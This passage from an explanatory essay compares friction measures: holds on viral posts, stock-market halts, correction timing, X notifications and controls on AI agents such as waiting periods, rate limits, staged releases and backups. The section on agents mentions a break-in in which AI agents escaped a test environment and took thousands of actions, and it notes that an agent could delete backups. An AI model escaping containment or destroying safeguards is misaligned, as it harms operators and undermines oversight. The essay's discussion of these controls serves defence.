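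These are the company's own figures, and they cover messages of every kind, so useful health advice presumably spread less too. Even so, *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on friction, cites a model in which limits that ignore content raised the ratio of true to false messages. The model assumes that messages become distorted as people repeat them, so this benefit may not apply to an AI-made picture, which stays the same however often people forward it.

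### Holding a fast-spreading post

When a post is spreading unusually fast, a platform can also stop recommending it until someone has reviewed it. People can still see the post on its author's page and share it themselves. If the reviewer finds that it breaks the rules, the platform removes it. Otherwise, the platform starts recommending it again. Several American policy experts promoted this idea in 2020 as a "circuit breaker" (Fortune, 2020; MPR News, 2020).

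The best-known estimates come from Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They modeled 454 bursts of false or misleading claims on Twitter during the 2020 US election, with about 10.5 million posts, and simulated the effects of different measures.

| Measure in the model | Fewer posts in total |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts about the claim after 30 minutes | 94% |
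| Remove them after 4 hours | 56% |
| Reduce "virality" by 10% after 4 hours | 45% |
| Everyone shares 10% less | 26% |
| Several modest measures combined | 53% |
| A stricter combination | 63% |

The removal figures roughly match the halving rule, under which 94% of the spread is still to come after 30 minutes and 63% after four hours.

It seems odd that a 10% cut in virality could do almost as much as removal. The reason is that "virality" in this model isn't a number of views. It measures how much attention a topic is getting, and the expected number of posts rises exponentially with it:

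expected posts in five minutes = exp(baseline + effect of virality)

Suppose the baseline is 0 and the effect of virality is 5. The model then predicts exp(5), or about 148 posts. Reducing the effect by 10%, to 4.5, lowers this to 90, a drop of 39%. Fewer posts also mean less virality in the next five minutes. A platform would therefore have to intervene quite strongly to achieve a "10% reduction", and the model doesn't show which change to a feed would be enough.

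The modest combination applied a hold to only 5% of the bursts after two hours, and removed a fifth of those after four. It also included prompts, which were assumed to make everyone share 10% less, and bans on some accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread misinformation. Even if the hold had stopped the selected bursts completely, it could have prevented only about 5% of posts on average, so nearly all of the 53% must come from the prompts and bans.

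No one has tested these combinations on a real platform, and people may respond in ways that the model leaves out. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) simulated bans on accounts that spread low-quality content. The remaining users reshared more after the bans, so simply deleting the banned accounts' past activity from the data overstated the benefit of the most effective bans. A hold might also help less than estimated if another false post took the held post's place in people's feeds.

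In October 2020, Facebook put a hold on a New York Post story about corruption allegations against Joe Biden's family, recommending it less while fact-checkers considered it. Zuckerberg (2024) wrote to Congress that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Facebook shouldn't have demoted it. He added that the company no longer demotes posts in the US while it waits for fact-checkers.

Facebook's automatic system for reviewing viral posts caught the New York Post link before it spread widely, according to New Public's *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts*. But in August 2021 a man who threatened to set off a bomb outside the US Capitol streamed live on Facebook for five hours before moderators cut him off. A system that responds to popularity can easily miss a dangerous video with a small audience.

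### What stock markets do

For decades, stock exchanges have stopped trading during crashes. In the US, a steep enough fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, halts trading on every exchange. On four days in March 2020, the index fell 7% from the previous day's close, which stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall would have caused another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall would have ended trading for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in single stocks after sharp price movements.

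The pause is meant to give traders time to take in the news and agree on a new price. Garland and colleagues say such measures are widely thought to make markets more stable in the long run, but that economists debate whether they always achieve their aims. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same crash without the halt. China had a discouraging experience with a rule, introduced in January 2016, that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the market closed.

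After a trading halt, buyers and sellers set the price, so no one has to decide who is right. A held post needs a reviewer, or the hold only delays its spread. Market-wide halts are also rare, while posts go viral all day. If 2,000 posts a day exceeded the limit and each took 15 minutes to review, a platform would need about 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. And a market-wide halt covers every US exchange, but a hold on one platform doesn't stop copies from spreading on others.

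Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* points out that a market halt responds to a collapse, while a platform would have to respond to rapid growth. Important true news also spreads rapidly.

### Slowing AI agents

A waiting period gives people time to stop an agent's action before it takes effect. The agent requests the action, and software carries it out after a set time unless a person or an automatic check cancels it. This suits irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or an email, but it helps only if a person or an automatic check examines the request during the wait.

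Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour job and, as in the earlier example, only eight are irreversible. Suppose also that the waiting period is 30 minutes.

| Rule | Time added to the job |
|---|---|
| Wait before every action | 500 hours |
| Wait before the 8 irreversible actions, with the agent idle | 4 hours |
| The same, but the agent does other work meanwhile | At most 30 minutes |

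In the last case the job takes up to 6% longer. It takes longer still if later steps depend on a delayed one, for example if the agent needs a customer's answer to an email before it can continue.

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It restricts good and bad actions alike, but it limits the damage before someone notices a problem. If an agent can send only 20 emails an hour and someone spots a mistake within the hour, at most 20 customers get the wrong message. Banks use similar limits. Garland and colleagues mention credit card spending limits and banks that freeze an account after unusual activity until they have verified the customer's identity.

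Limits on individual agents may not be enough when many work together. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in each averaged one recorded action every four hours, a pace that almost any individual limit would have allowed. A joint limit of 20 actions an hour would have allowed only about 2,200 of the 17,600 recorded actions, but the company would have had to enforce it outside the test environment that the agents had escaped from.

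In a staged release, an agent changes a small part of a system first. If it updates 1% of 10,000 servers and then waits an hour, a fault that appears within that hour breaks 100 servers instead of all of them. This doesn't help with faults that take weeks to appear, or with leaked secrets, since a single copy of a private file can be enough to do the harm.

Backups can make an irreversible action reversible. If software copies a database before an agent deletes it, the deletion doesn't need a waiting period. Restoring an hourly backup loses at most an hour of work. The agent shouldn't have access to wherever the company keeps the backup, because it could delete that too. Companies would still need waiting periods for actions like sending email, because a backup can't recall an email that someone has read.

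### When a correction changes beliefs

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested whether it is better to label headlines as true or false before, while or after people read them. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and some saw it just after reading and rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

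People who had seen the tags after reading misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group. Tags shown during reading reduced errors by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand reduced errors by 5.7% in one experiment and increased them by 6.6% in the other. The researchers suggest that a tag works as feedback when people have just made up their minds, which makes it easier to remember.

This weakens the claim that a correction is useless once someone has read the post, but it doesn't show that slow corrections work better than fast ones. The corrections shown "after" came immediately after the headlines, not 15 hours later. The researchers note that delayed feedback can work better than immediate feedback, but they didn't test longer delays. They also had participants judge every headline, whereas people scrolling through a feed may not form an opinion that a correction could change.

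Much of the advantage came from true headlines, which people were more likely to believe a week later if the tag had appeared after the headline. For false headlines alone, tags shown during or after reading reduced belief, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The benefit may also fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a two-week study, found that warnings about false political headlines helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

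A late correction also has to reach the people who read the false post. In the experiments, everyone assigned to see tags saw them, but outside the experiments many readers never return to a post. If a tag cuts errors by 25.3% when it appears after reading and 8.6% when it appears during reading, the later tag has to reach about a third of readers to prevent as many errors as a tag that everyone sees while reading.

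### Messages to people who saw the post

In July 2026, Elon Musk announced that X would send people a chat message when a post they had interacted with was corrected. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, notes that X has sent notifications for the same purpose since 2023, though people may be more likely to notice a chat message. On 9 July the feature was not yet live and had no launch date, according to Ammon News' *Elon Musk says X will send DMs when posts you’ve engaged with* (2026). There seem to be no later reports that X has launched it.

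Such messages would probably reach only a small share of a post's readers. If 3% of readers like the post, repost it or reply, a message to all of them still misses the other 97%. But the 3% are useful to reach, because those who reposted the claim can delete their repost or tell their followers that it was wrong.

X's existing notifications typically go out about 39 hours after the post because X waits 24 hours after a note appears. The wait is meant to avoid reporting a correction that X later withdraws. X could send messages sooner for notes that its scoring model rates as stable. It could also notify people who only viewed the post, though many would probably ignore such messages if they came often.

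### True and urgent posts

A hold also delays true posts. If one in 20 fast-spreading posts is false, a hold based on speed alone delays 19 other posts for every false one. Most can wait, but a warning about a flood or a gunman can't. A platform could exempt the emergency services, but this wouldn't help a witness who sees the danger before they do.

A narrower rule, holding only posts that name a suspect the police have not named, would delay fewer posts. In Southport, reviewers could have applied it within minutes, even though they could not yet have known that the name was false. The rule would also delay posts that give a correct name, but that seems reasonable when a false one can lead to a riot.

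Someone still has to write and apply the rule, and a government or platform owner could use it to slow criticism. One answer is to slow everyone equally. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue for rules on design, such as requiring a delay before a post appears. They compare these rules to existing American rules on when, where and how people may speak, which don't depend on what is said. But a delay for everyone would also slow people who reply to a false post with accurate information.

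Platforms also have a commercial reason not to slow anything, because they earn more when people use them more. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, made users describe more than a person's race when they reported someone suspicious. According to Garland and colleagues, Nextdoor said racial profiling fell by 75%, but the number of people who gave up on the form rose by 50%.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, found a similar drawback when they simulated Italian Twitter. A chronological feed made the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlap more, but reduced retweeting. They then designed a change that increased retweeting, but it raised audience overlap only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did.

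If only one platform slows down, users who want instant news can go elsewhere, and so can people who spread false claims. Stock exchanges avoid this problem because market-wide trading halts apply to all of them. Legislators could require similar holds from all large platforms, although they would then have a say in which posts count as dangerous.

Companies that run AI agents have less to lose from waiting periods, since a typical job might take only a few per cent longer. They will face the most pressure to skip the wait when the irreversible action is the whole job, as in automated trading, because a rival's agent could buy the same shares in the meantime.
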